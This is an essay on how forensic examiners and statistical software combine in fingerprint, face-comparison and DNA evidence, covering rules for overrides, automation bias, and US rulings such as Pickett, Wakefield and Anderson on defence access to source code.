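Calling every conflict inconclusive produces the fewest errors but discards information. When the examiner answers "same source" and the software does not, that pair of answers is 12.5 times more probable if the prints share a source than if they do not, and a jury that hears "inconclusive" will not learn this. A laboratory could instead report the disagreement with its likelihood ratio. It would first have to test its examiners and its program on the same pairs of prints, because separate error rates do not show how often both are wrong on the same pair.

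The third rule looks best only because the other examiner is assumed to be right on 80% of the pairs where an examiner and the program disagree. Those pairs are probably harder than average, and if the other examiner were right on 60% of them, the rule would give 954 correct identifications and about 9 false ones.

That examiner's independence matters too. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a workflow in which at least two examiners must agree on each latent print, with a third, fourth and fifth added if they do not. Each one repeats the whole search without knowing who examined the print before or what they concluded. To settle a disagreement between an examiner and software in the same way, a laboratory would also have to hide the software's result. It should include some prints on which there was no disagreement, or examiners will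 soon learn that a request for another examination means there was one.

At levels 2 and 3, Swofford and Champod leave conflicts between examiner and software to written procedures, and recommend the protocols of Montani and colleagues as a reasonable framework. Those protocols deal with disagreements between experts, who can show each other the features they relied on, and one may realise that they missed something. A program cannot take part in that part of the process, so someone at the laboratory has to find out why it produced its result.

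The obvious first check is the input, since most of the early conflicts over FRStat came from how examiners had marked the prints. The second is whether the program was suitable for the sample. Only a conflict that remains after both checks is a real difference about the evidence. The procedure also has to apply these checks to some cases without a conflict. Otherwise the laboratory will correct only the mistakes that produce disagreement.

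### The case against overrides

Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist at Aston University in Britain, objects to letting examiners adjust or overrule a program's result. He and Reinoud Stoel of the Netherlands Forensic Institute set out much of the argument in 2014, in a reply to Chris Lennard. Lennard, an Australian professor, had said that "the evidence is the expert opinion and not the statistic" and proposed that fingerprint and DNA experts consult a statistical model but report their own opinion.

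In *Forensic Strength of Evidence Statements Should Preferably be Likelihood Ratios*, Morrison and Stoel tested this proposal on Lennard's own example. A fingerprint expert had identified a print and attributed the visible differences to distorted skin, but according to a model of skin distortion, normal distortion could not explain them. Lennard did not specify whether the expert should overrule the model or the reverse. Follow­ing the expert whenever both support the same conclusion would not be enough either. If the model gives a likelihood ratio of 20 and the expert is certain, they agree on the direction but disagree greatly about the strength of the evidence.

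The main objection to letting examiners change a program's results is that validation measures only the program's errors. If an examiner changes some of the results, the error rate from validation no longer applies to what the court receives, because the method now includes the examiner's changes. Examiners also cannot always reliably explain why they changed a result, because people often misjudge the reasons for their own decisions.

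Suppose a program gives the wrong answer for 2 of 100 pairs. An examiner reviews all 100 answers and reverses 5 of them, including both errors. The other three reversals turn correct answers into wrong ones:

errors after overrides = 2 − 2 + 3 = 3

The examiner found every mistake the program made and still raised the error rate from 2% to 3%. In general, let e be the program's error rate, s the share of its errors that the examiner corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the examiner wrongly changes. Then

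new error rate = e × (1 − s) + (1 − e) × f

This is lower than e only if f is less than s × e / (1 − e). If the software makes 2 errors in 100 cases, an examiner who catches both must override fewer than 2 of the 98 correct answers to lower the error rate. If it makes 2 errors in 1,000, the examiner must override fewer than 2 of the 998 correct answers. Overrides therefore become harder to justify as software improves, even if the examiner is as skilled as before.

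The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but a court would not. If the program's two errors were false identifications, and the examiner could only downgrade an identification to inconclusive, the five overrides would remove both false identifications but also three correct ones. Many people would accept that exchange. A rule that lets examiners withdraw an identification but never add one is much easier to defend than a general power to overrule the program.

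In *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, Morrison (2022) calls it "pernicious" to feed a system's output into a subjective judgement, because the technology can give the result a false appearance of scientific validity. The practice is common in his own field, forensic voice comparison. In a survey published in 2019, most practitioners who used automatic systems said they combined them with listening and personal judgement.

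Lennard argued that a model's result changes when its assumptions change, whereas the expert's opinion should stay the same. Morrison and Stoel replied that experts also make assumptions, but less openly. If the model's result changes substantially and the expert's opinion does not, it is hard to see how the model informed that opinion.

### A combining rule learned from data

Morrison and Stoel recommend testing the examiner and the statistical system on the same material, under conditions like those of the case, and using in court whichever performs better. They do not want to exclude examiners' judgements on principle. If a laboratory wants to use both, they want it to decide in advance on an explicit rule for combining them, derived from data. They suggest a method such as logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate same-source from different-source pairs in a set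 of known samples.

Such a rule might take this form, with invented weights:

log₁₀(combined ratio) = −0.2 + 0.8 × log₁₀(program's ratio) + 0.6 × log₁₀(examiner's ratio)

Suppose the program gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and the examiner's opinion corresponds to a ratio of 0.1, which mildly favours different sources. The logarithms are 3 and −1, so the right-hand side is −0.2 + 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.6, and the combined ratio is about 40, which lies between the two. If the examiner's opinion had been neutral (a ratio of 1), the combined ratio would have been about 160, so the examiner's doubt reduces it by a factor of four. The laboratory can test the rule on new pairs, as it would any other method.

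The rule needs a number for the examiner's opinion. Researchers can calculate one from a black-box study, such as the 2011 test, which gave a ratio of roughly 420 for an identification. Morrison (2025), in *Commentary on Aggadi N Zeller K Busey T*, accepts that converting examiners' conclusions into numbers could be a quicker way to get likelihood ratios for firearms and fingerprints, and a step towards fully statistical methods. But an average ratio for all identifications is crude, because it gives a hesitant identification the same weight as a confident one.

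### When a sample falls outside the tested conditions

The best reply to Morrison is that a program's error rate applies only to samples like those it was tested on. An examiner may notice that the case sample is different, such as a smear on a curved metal lid.

*From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) shows how much voice comparison depends on the expert's choice of test recordings. The recordings in a case may differ in background noise, microphone, language, vocal effort or the speaker's health. The expert chooses test recordings that share the relevant conditions, and the program uses them to convert its score into a likelihood ratio. If the expert overlooks a condition, the ratio can be too high or too low, and validation will not reveal the problem because it uses the same unsuitable recordings.

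Programs that learn from examples can also rely on irrelevant details. Durán and colleagues mention a well-known image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, whereas a person would know that a husky can stand in snow too.

Morrison agrees that someone has to judge whether the test data suit the case, but he wants the practitioner to do so before analysing the items, when nobody can know whether the decision will help the prosecution or the defence. The dispute is therefore mainly about examiners who find a reason to distrust the program after seeing its result. Some of these reasons will be valid, but an examiner who dislikes a result will look harder for something unusual about the sample than one who is content with it.

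If a print falls outside the conditions in which the program was tested, the program's result is uninformative, and the examiner is often right to set it aside. But an uninformative result is no reason to report the opposite. The examiner's own opinion may be no better supported, since few black-box studies include smeared prints on curved metal, so setting the program aside does not justify reporting an identification with the usual confidence.

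An examiner may also override the program because they have seen something it does not measure. In the seven-case firearms test by Riva and colleagues, examiners relied on scratches in an area that the software had cut out. Such marks are real evidence, and a program that leaves them out will sometimes be wrong. A data-based rule could give them weight, provided examiners record them the same way in every test pair.

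Not everyone in Morrison's field accepts his standard of validation. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) rejects the idea that there is only one acceptable way to validate voice comparison and proposes competency tests for individual experts. Such tests could also cover overrides. If an examiner reviewed a program's answers on several hundred pairs with known answers, the results would show whether the examiner's overrides made the answers more or less accurate, and the combination of examiner and program would have been tested.

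An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would take pairs of samples whose origin is known, including some outside the program's tested conditions, and compare three sets of answers: the program's alone, examiners' alone, and the program's after examiners had reviewed them. If Morrison is right, overrides will introduce at least as many errors as they correct, whereas if his critics are right, examiners will override mostly on the unusual samples and will usually be correct there. The researchers should also ask half the examiners to flag unusual samples before seeing any result. If those examiners flag the same samples that the others override, there is little reason to leave the decision until after the result is known.

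The experiment would have to be large because overrides are rare. At 5 overrides per 100 pairs, a test with 1,000 pairs would yield about 50. If 30 of them were correct, the evidence would be weak, since coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in ten. With 4,000 pairs and 200 overrides, coin tosses would get at least 120 right only about 3 times in 1,000. Including more unusual samples would reduce the number of pairs needed, but the researchers would have to adjust for how often those samples occur in casework.

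### Combining independent judgements of faces

Face comparison provides the best evidence on combining people with software. Researchers have tested a method in which the person and the program judge each pair of faces separately and a formula averages their answers, so neither overrules the other. A 2018 study led by Jonathon Phillips of NIST found that this generally improved accuracy. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues then examined when it helps and when it does harm in *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025).

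The researchers reused answers from 73 people who had looked at 84 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person. The 73 were 27 forensic face examiners, 32 university students and 14 people without face-comparison training who had attended a professional meeting on the subject. Each person had 30 seconds per pair and rated it from 1 (sure it was the same person) to 5 (sure it was different people). A neural network scored the same pairs for similarity. The researchers rescaled its scores to match the human ratings and averaged them with each person's ratings.

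Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher match rating or score than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The network scored 0.947, better than most of the people.

| Arrangement | Average AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| Network averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.874 |
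| Network averaged only with people of similar accuracy, otherwise alone | 0.969 | 0.947 |

Averaging helped overall, but 18 of the 73 combinations did worse than the network alone. The benefit tended to shrink as the gap in accuracy between person and network grew (correlation −0.90). A person's AUC could be up to about 0.092 below the network's and still improve the result, so someone with an AUC of 0.86 was worth including even though the network was clearly better.

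A simple model explains why a weaker judge can help. Suppose each judge's rating separates same-person from different-person pairs by a distance d, measured in units of that judge's random error, and that the errors are independent. Averaging two judges with equally large errors gives

combined d = (d₁ + d₂) / √2

This is greater than d₁, the better judge's distance, whenever d₂ is more than about 41% of d₁. For a network with an AUC of 0.947, the model predicts that adding the judgement of anyone with an AUC above about 0.75 would help. The actual threshold was about 0.855. One likely reason is that the errors were not independent, since poor lighting or an awkward pose can mislead both a person and a network. The scales may also have been poorly matched.

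The same model shows the advantage of learned weights. If the formula gives each judge the best possible weight, the combined distance is √(d₁² + d₂²), which is never smaller than d₁, so a weak judge adds little but does no harm. With an equal average, a weak judge can reduce the combined distance, which is why Phillips and colleagues had to leave the weakest people out.

The selective method looks slightly better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose the limit of 0.092 using the same people they then tested it on. Combining people with a network gave similar results on a second set of photographs, with an even wider limit. To use the method, a laboratory would need to measure each examiner's accuracy on images like those in its cases and update the limit whenever it changed its software. A much better program might leave few examiners close enough to it in accuracy to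 help.

Two people can also do well without software. When Phillips and colleagues paired people to maximise the whole group's accuracy, the pairs were about as accurate as the selective combination with the network. Random pairs were far worse. In the second set of photographs, even the best pairing was less accurate than the selective combination, because every weak judge still needed a partner.

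### When people see the software's answer

In most workplaces, a person sees the program's answer and then decides. Phillips and colleagues cite 2024 face-matching experiments by Daniel Carragher and colleagues and by Melina Mueller and colleagues, in which participants worked this way and knew in advance how accurate the program was. The person and program together could be less accurate than the program alone. Participants sometimes overruled correct answers even though they knew the program was generally better than they were.

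The 5 overrides explain this result. An averaging formula gives the person's view the same weight in every pair, whereas a supervisor can ignore the program's answer entirely. The two kinds of study used different people, photographs and programs, so the contrast between them is only suggestive. A direct test would have the same participants work under both arrangements.

One of the few detailed studies of experts using software on real cases comes from crime linkage, in which police analysts compare behaviour, place and time, rather than physical traces, to find offences that the same person may have committed. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) watched six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency use a program that ranks past offences by their probability of being linked to a new one. The analysts worked on up to three real series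 of sexual offences over 16 sessions. In each session, the program showed the 20 highest-ranked offences. At least one was truly linked, but neither the analysts nor the researchers in the room knew this.

The researchers tracked the analysts' eye movements and mouse clicks, focusing especially on their use of a table of the offenders' recorded behaviour. The table did not depend on the program's predictions and resembled those that analysts already made by hand. Analysts opened it 279 times, and at least ten times in 12 of the 16 sessions. In 260 of the 279 cases, they used it to compare the new offence with a single candidate. Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the analysts trusted the program only partly and often checked its suggestions.

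Individual analysts differed widely from the average. One opened the table 38 times in the first session and kept it open for more than two hours in total. Another opened it four times in the first session and once in each of the next two, for 19 seconds and then 11. That analyst may have been checking other databases, which the equipment did not record, or may have come to trust the ranking. A laboratory that relies on its examiners to check software needs to know how each of them behaves, not just the average, because a case may go to the least careful one.

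One of the program's charts displayed incorrect data by mistake, and the participants noticed and raised it. They had the expertise and the means to check it, unlike an analyst faced with a four-person DNA mixture. But the study did not measure how many true links the participants found, or whether they would have found more without the rankings. It shows that experts can remain critical of software, at least over a few sessions with researchers present, but not that their checking makes the final decisions more accurate.

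### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

People who see a program's answer may accept a wrong one with too little checking (automation bias) or reject the answer of a program that is more accurate than they are (algorithm aversion). A laboratory cannot tell which problem it has from the number of overrides, because the same examiner can accept most of a program's errors and reject some of its correct answers. It would need samples whose correct answers are known to count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately.

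People are most clearly averse to a program when they have seen it make mistakes, as in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. Expertise makes this aversion stronger. Swofford and Champod describe experiments from the 1980s in which Hal Arkes and colleagues gave people a simple rule that could improve their judgements. Those who had expertise, or thought they did, used the rule less, performed worse and were more confident. Rewards for accuracy also reduced use of the rule and lowered performance. The only change that helped was warning people that those who abandoned the rule did worse.

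Jennifer Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency in people without expertise. When participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph or predicted how popular a song would be, they followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference was weaker when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among experienced forecasters, whose accuracy suffered as a result.

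This research suggests that aversion would be common among forensic examiners, because they have expertise, their conclusions have serious consequences, and they normally have an opinion of their own. Swofford and Champod report that practitioners who could use algorithms in their decisions tended to disregard them in favour of their own judgement. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

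However, expertise does not protect examiners from automation bias. The order of a candidate list influenced the qualified examiners in Dror and Wertheim's experiments. An examiner can ignore a program's advice about a conclusion and still let its ranking direct their attention, and may not think of the ranking as advice.

How far examiners defer to software can also change over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite studies in which a program's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later answers. In hospitals, staff who receive too many alerts start to ignore them. Osborne describes the reverse, in which people stop looking closely because a tool keeps appearing to be right. Forensic examiners may be especially prone to this because they rarely learn the true answer in a case.

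Short trials miss such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a program repeatedly. They divide the overall effect into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses the program, and the habituation effect is the further change from repeated use. Suppose a program at first helps examiners reach 4 more correct conclusions per 100 comparisons, but growing complacency later reduces that gain by 3. The lasting benefit is 1 more correct conclusion per 100 comparisons, but researchers who studied only first-time users would report 4.

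Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect as the difference in performance between people who have lost a program they were used to and people who never had it. This matters to a laboratory whose examiners must still work unaided when a sample is unsuitable for the software. They propose measuring all these effects by randomly assigning people to use the program throughout, never use it, start at different times or stop at different times. Many trials instead switch the program on and off from case to case for the same person. This can bias the results because using the program on earlier cases may affect how the person handles later cases without it.

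### Recording the opinion before the result

The benefit in the face studies came from combining the network's scores with judgements that people had made without seeing them. A laboratory that wants the same benefit has to obtain the examiner's judgement before showing them the score. Once the examiner has seen the score, their judgement partly repeats it, and no formula can remove that overlap.

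A suitable procedure has four steps.

1. The examiner looks at the trace and records whether it falls within the conditions in which the laboratory tested the program.
2. The examiner compares the two items and records an opinion on a graded scale, with the features that support it.
3. The laboratory runs the program and applies a fixed rule to the two results.
4. If the examiner then wants to change anything, the file keeps the original opinion, the new one and the reason.

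The first step answers much of Morrison's objection, because the examiner rejects unsuitable samples without knowing what result the program would give. The graded scale in the second step matters because, as Phillips and colleagues point out, a rating also captures how confident a person is. The fourth step allows for a genuine late discovery, such as a second print under the first, but makes it visible. A reviewer can also see whether the reasons for changes appear only in cases where the program contradicted the examiner.

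Examiners who record their opinion first lose the main advantage of level 3, which is being able to use the measurement while they study the marks. The order may also make aversion worse, since people in the experiments by Logg and colleagues valued an algorithm's estimate less when they had to choose between it and their own. An examiner who has just written down an identification has a reason to defend it. The procedure therefore protects against automation bias more than against aversion, and it works best if a fixed rule, rather than the examiner, sets the weight given to the program's result.

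Recording an examiner's opinion before they see the software's result cannot work in the same way for complex DNA mixtures, because the analyst has no independent opinion to record. The laboratory can only fix the settings and the grounds for rejecting a run in advance. For fingerprints and firearms, the records would gradually show how often each examiner disagrees with the program and changes their mind, but not who was right. To find that out, the laboratory has to mix pairs of known origin into ordinary casework, so that examiners treat them like any other case.

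## Who answers for the result in court

Hidden test cases show how often a laboratory errs, but a defendant disputes a single result. Someone who answers for that result must be able to explain how it was reached, face questions on it under oath, correct it if it is wrong and bear some of the consequences. An examiner who compares two fingerprints by eye can at least attempt all four. When a program calculates the result, the laboratory's witness may know the data entered and the number produced, but be unable to defend the calculation.

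The duties then have to be divided among more people. A reasonable division would look like this.

| Who | Software informs | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Explains and defends the opinion, and withdraws it if it proves wrong | Explains the inputs, settings and rejected runs |
| Laboratory | Answers for the examiner's competence and the rule for conflicts | Answers for validation under its own conditions, and reruns old cases after an error comes to light |
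| Developer | Explains what the score measures and where it fails | Defends the model, discloses and repairs errors, and keeps old versions |
| Court | Decides whether the jury may hear the examiner | Decides whether the jury may hear the program's result and what the defence may inspect |

As software takes over more of the examiner's judgement, the developer's share of responsibility for the result grows most, yet the developer is often a private company with no direct duty to the defendant. After an error, a laboratory may have to reopen cases and a developer may lose customers, but the harm to a person convicted on a wrong result is far greater.

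Courts can hold a laboratory responsible for its part in a result. NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a case page from an association of American defence lawyers, describes a 2025 federal ruling that excluded DNA evidence. The judge pointed to gaps in that laboratory's capabilities and to the government's failure to give the laboratory necessary facts. Six biological relatives had used the comforter that carried the DNA, which made the testing unusually complex. The government appealed.

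### State v. Pickett: may the defence see the code?

US courts use two main tests to decide whether a jury may hear scientific evidence. Under the older *Frye* test, the relevant scientists must generally accept the method. Under the *Daubert* test, which federal courts use, the judge assesses the method's reliability by considering whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards for its use, and whether scientists generally accept it.

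In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man a few blocks away, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. The DNA from the guns did not meet the criteria for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to the revolver and the mask but did not link the other man to any sample.

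Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, testified for two days at a *Frye* hearing. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for TrueAllele's source code and records of its development and bugs. Cybergenetics offered a supervised viewing under video surveillance. The defence expert would have been allowed to take notes only by hand and would have automatically owed $1 million for any breach. The two sides could not agree on terms, and the trial judge denied the defence's request.

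In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision. They held that when prosecutors rely on novel probabilistic genotyping software, the defence may examine its code and development records under a protective order if it first shows a particular need. A trial judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and any other relevant facts. Pickett met this standard with a 24-page declaration from Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who had already reviewed the code of two similar programs.

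The judges reasoned that validation studies had not examined whether TrueAllele's code correctly carried out its published method. Of the 36 studies prosecutors cited, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and six of those listed Perlin as an author. Upturn, a technology policy group, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study cited. Eighteen courts had already refused defendants access to the code, but the judges found that those courts had relied heavily on Perlin's testimony, his studies and each other's rulings.

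The judges' two main examples are FST, New York City's program, and STRmix, and the FST example is stronger. A reading of FST's code revealed that the software silently left out some markers. The judges wrote that analysts found errors in STRmix after a court forced its developers to reveal the code, but later in the same opinion they acknowledged that testing had detected those errors first. STRmix's developers disputed some of what outside groups had told the court about the program (STRmix, 2021).

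The ruling left open whether TrueAllele was reliable and sent the case back so that the defence could investigate. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that the state's lawyers asked for reconsideration.

### People v. Wakefield: can a program be a witness?

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. John Wakefield, who was convicted in New York of strangling a man in 2010, argued that the witness against him was the source code of TrueAllele, the program used to analyse the DNA evidence. He said the program drew its own inferences from the DNA and its developer, Mark Perlin, merely repeated them.

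TrueAllele had made the evidence look much stronger. The state police laboratory disregarded low peaks and could calculate a statistic for only two of the four samples, 1 in 1,088 for the back of the victim's collar and 1 in 422 for his forearm. TrueAllele used all the peaks and gave ratios of 170 quintillion and 56.1 million for the same samples. For the other two, it gave ratios of 5.88 billion for the cord and 303 billion for the front of the collar.

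In *People v Wakefield* (2022), Chief Judge DiFiore, writing for New York's highest court, agreed with Wakefield that TrueAllele's report was testimonial because Cybergenetics had prepared it at the prosecutors' request for use against him. The right to confront witnesses therefore applied to it. But she held that the source code was not the witness, since nobody can cross-examine it. An analyst had set the parameters, and both Perlin and the analyst who ran the laboratory's DNA test had testified.

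Besides arguing that the program was a witness, Wakefield asked for its code. When the trial judge asked how anyone would cross-examine a computer program, the defence replied that its experts would read the code before it questioned Perlin. The appeal court held that Wakefield had not properly preserved this argument and had not shown a particular need for the code. It also upheld the finding that TrueAllele had general acceptance.

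The case was unlikely to expose a hidden error, because the defence called no expert at the *Frye* hearing and its trial expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord, though he suggested it might have got there indirectly. Judge Jenny Rivera would have required independent access to the code before any finding of general acceptance, but she voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. She also noted Perlin's testimony that his team had made no effort to keep earlier versions of the program. Without the old version, nobody can rerun an old case exactly to find out whether a later correction would have changed the result.

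Perlin was an unusually well-qualified witness because he had designed the software. For many laboratories, the witness is an analyst who uses a program that someone else wrote. A court that follows *Wakefield* in such a case would have a person to question, but that person might not be able to explain the calculation.

Likelihood ratios are hard to explain, even for judges who have studied them. The *Wakefield* opinion reports that it was 5.88 billion times more probable that Wakefield had contributed to the DNA on the cord than that an unrelated Black person had. The *Pickett* judges likewise described a likelihood ratio as comparing the probability that a named person contributed with the probability that someone else did. Both descriptions are examples of the prosecutor's fallacy, because the ratio compares how probable the DNA findings are under each of the two propositions. An expert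 witness has to be ready to correct a lawyer or judge who makes this mistake.

### Smith v. Arizona: can another expert stand in?

In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which the analyst who did the laboratory work did not testify. That analyst had tested suspected drugs and recorded the results, but left the laboratory before Jason Smith's trial. A second analyst, who had taken no part in the tests, used the records to give what prosecutors called an independent opinion that the items were illegal drugs.

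The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had used the statements in the first analyst's records as evidence of their truth, not merely to explain the second analyst's opinion, because that opinion had value only if the statements were true. If the statements were also testimonial, Smith had a right to question the person who made them. The justices left the Arizona courts to decide whether they were testimonial.

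Several people often work on the same DNA case. Suppose one analyst decides that four people contributed to a mixture and runs the program, and a colleague testifies at the trial. If the colleague's opinion depends on the first analyst's written reasons for choosing four, the defence has a good argument under *Smith* that the first analyst must appear. The colleague could probably avoid the problem by going back to the stored data, choosing the number of contributors independently and rerunning the program. This is easier than repeating a drug test because running a program does not use up the sample.

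However, a new run would not replace the earlier laboratory work. Accurso's *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction Because Testifying Criminalist Not Shown* describes a robbery case from Queens. The appeal court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not shown that their witness was sufficiently involved in the final step of that work, in which the laboratory generates the DNA profile.

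*Smith* is also limited to what an absent person stated, and many American courts have held that raw output from a machine is not a person's statement. This limit matters more as software takes over more of the work. If a program chose the number of contributors itself, the defence would have one fewer human statement to challenge. *Wakefield* partly closes this gap by treating the whole report as testimonial, but the decision binds only New York's courts.

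### The Anderson case: five other programs

In October 2019, police in Centre County, Pennsylvania, found a pistol in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's identity card. Anderson had a previous conviction, so possessing the gun was a federal crime. The state police laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not say whether any was his. The software TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of his being a contributor.

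In *United States v. Anderson*, the defendant asked the trial court to exclude the TrueAllele result. Judge Brann (2023) heard from Perlin for the prosecution and two computer scientists for the defence. He found that all five *Daubert* factors favoured TrueAllele and ruled that the result could go before the jury. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and received 78 months in prison.

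Perlin had testified that only 1 person in 146 trillion would match the gun as strongly as Anderson did, and he called this an error rate. Brann held that it was not an error rate, at least not for the method. The figure came from the same program and mathematics as the disputed result. If TrueAllele's model is right, no more than 1 non-contributor in 11.5 trillion can get a ratio as high as Anderson's, so a figure like 1 in 146 trillion would be expected. But an error in the model would make the figure wrong too.

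Brann turned to a 2014 study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory for a real error rate. The study compared 100 genotypes from casework with 10,000 random profiles, which gave a million comparisons with people who should not match. Such a study can show that high ratios for the wrong person are rare, but it cannot measure an error that happens once in 146 trillion comparisons.

A federal appeal court upheld the ruling in March 2026. Judge Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, wrote that TrueAllele was reliable enough for a federal trial and that cross-examination was the place to raise any flaws. He cited a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, from the Virginia study. But he also cited the figure of 1 in 146 trillion as an estimated error rate, without mentioning that Brann had refused to treat it as one.

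Bove also gave weight to a test that Brann's analysis had not relied on. Cybergenetics had run the data through five programs made by others, and Bove described each result as similar to TrueAllele's. His opinion does not give the figures, but Perlin himself does in a Forensic Magazine column, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*.

| Program | Likelihood ratio | TrueAllele's ratio divided by this one |
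|---|---|---|
| likeLTD 5.5 | 1,710 | 6.7 billion |
| Lab Retriever | 2,300 | 5 billion |
| LRmix | 111 million | 100,000 |
| likeLTD 6.3 | 2.56 trillion | 4.5 |
| EuroForMix | 17.2 trillion | 0.7 |

All five programs favoured the proposition that Anderson had contributed, but only two gave a ratio near TrueAllele's. The other three are discrete programs, which ignore peak heights, and that is a good explanation for their lower ratios. The close agreement of the two programs that do use peak heights supports TrueAllele's result, but ratios of 1,710 and 11.5 trillion are still very different.

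The difference between the two ratios could decide another case. If the suspect were one of 1,001 people who might equally well have handled a gun, a ratio of 1,710 would give a probability of about 63% that the suspect contributed DNA, leaving considerable doubt. A ratio of 11.5 trillion would leave almost none. The gun in Anderson's case was in a bag with his identity card, so the odds were already much higher before anyone ran a program, and even a ratio of 1,710 would have been powerful evidence against him.

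Anderson also argued that he needed the source code. Bove called this a "fishing expedition". The defence already had the underlying algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 DNA profiles to try on it. Bove reasoned that *Daubert* requires that a method can be tested, and that the defence could have tested this one.

He also suggested comparing the change log with the published code of the other programs. That could reveal different modelling choices, but reading EuroForMix's code would not reveal a typing error in TrueAllele's. For fairness more generally, Bove relied on the prosecution's duties to disclose evidence. Those duties cover what the prosecution team possesses and do not bind the company, so they may not give a defendant access to the code if the prosecutors never possessed it, as in *Wakefield*.

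The defence's case also had weaknesses. One of its experts cited a software industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines would contain about 1,000 errors, but the average does not show whether any of them affects a likelihood ratio. In an earlier federal case, *United States v. Ellis*, a judge had let defence experts examine TrueAllele's code under a protective order. One of them testified for Anderson but did not identify a specific fault from that review.

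### Testing a program or reading its code

Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courts should treat some machine output like a witness's claim, because a jury has to trust the source. A machine can mislead because of its design, its inputs or a fault, even though it cannot lie under oath. Roth would let the defence test the program before trial, change its assumptions and look for inconsistent results. The defence could do this without calling the computer as a witness, so the holding in *Wakefield* that code cannot be cross-examined does not refute her argument.

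Access to forensic software helps only a defence team that can use it. Anderson's lawyers had a working copy of TrueAllele and thousands of profiles, but ran no tests that helped their case. Designing such tests takes time, money and an expert, which many defendants lack.

Edward Imwinkelried, an American evidence scholar, argues that validation studies normally provide better evidence of whether a program works than its code does. On his approach, the defence should show why testing is not enough in its case before it examines the code. For example, the sample might have more contributors than any in the studies. This approach saves courts from long disputes over code that might turn out to be harmless, and the STRmix errors that came to light through testing support it.

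FST is the best reason for doubt, since it had been through validation and its fault came to light only when outsiders read the code. A simple calculation shows how a study can miss a fault. Suppose that a coding error affects 1 sample in 1,000, and a laboratory validates the program on 300 mixtures. Then

chance that no test sample triggers the error = (1 − 1/1,000)^300 ≈ 74%

With 3,000 mixtures the chance falls to 5%. Even then, someone has to notice the error, and a ratio of 10 million that should have been 1 million will look reasonable. Testing is therefore good at finding common or large faults, while reading the code can find a rare fault if the reader knows where to look.

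Reading the code and testing the program work best together. Someone who reads the code may notice an unusual rule, such as FST's, which dropped a marker when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. They can then build a sample that triggers the rule and measure how much the ratio changes. If reviewers find such a rule but never run the program, the court has to guess at its effect, which was one of the problems with the average error rate in *Anderson*.

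A later New Jersey case shows that a defence can fail to keep software results out of court when its experts call for a review without doing one. Paul Caneiro, accused of murdering four people, challenged the results of STRmix. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Judge Lemieux (2025) admitted them after hearing twelve days of testimony and argument and considering more than 180 exhibits. By then New Jersey had replaced the *Frye* test in criminal cases with one closer to *Daubert*. The defence's computer scientists had told him that a full review was essential, but none of them had completed one. They had looked at the supporting documents and called them inadequate. In a brief, prosecutors complained that most of the defence experts had not even tried the program.

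### Trade secrets

Developers object to disclosure mainly because rivals could profit from it. In *Pickett*, Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a leaked copy of TrueAllele's code would be valuable to them. He also considered the code irrelevant to a criminal case. He estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take a person about eight and a half years, and said that anyone could test the program online instead.

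The estimate assumes a reviewer reads every line at the same slow pace. A reviewer with a specific question can go straight to the part that calculates the ratio, or to changes made since the last validation. That is one reason the defence also wanted the development records.

The New Jersey Appellate Division accepted that the code was a trade secret but thought a protective order could deal with the commercial risk of disclosure. The defence's proposed order would have barred experts who had an interest in competing software, kept the code on a stand-alone computer and made violations punishable. Courts already use such orders to protect companies' secrets in civil lawsuits. New Jersey's Supreme Court had also ordered the maker of a breath-alcohol device to disclose its code in *State v. Chun* (2008) for an independent review, which found significant errors.

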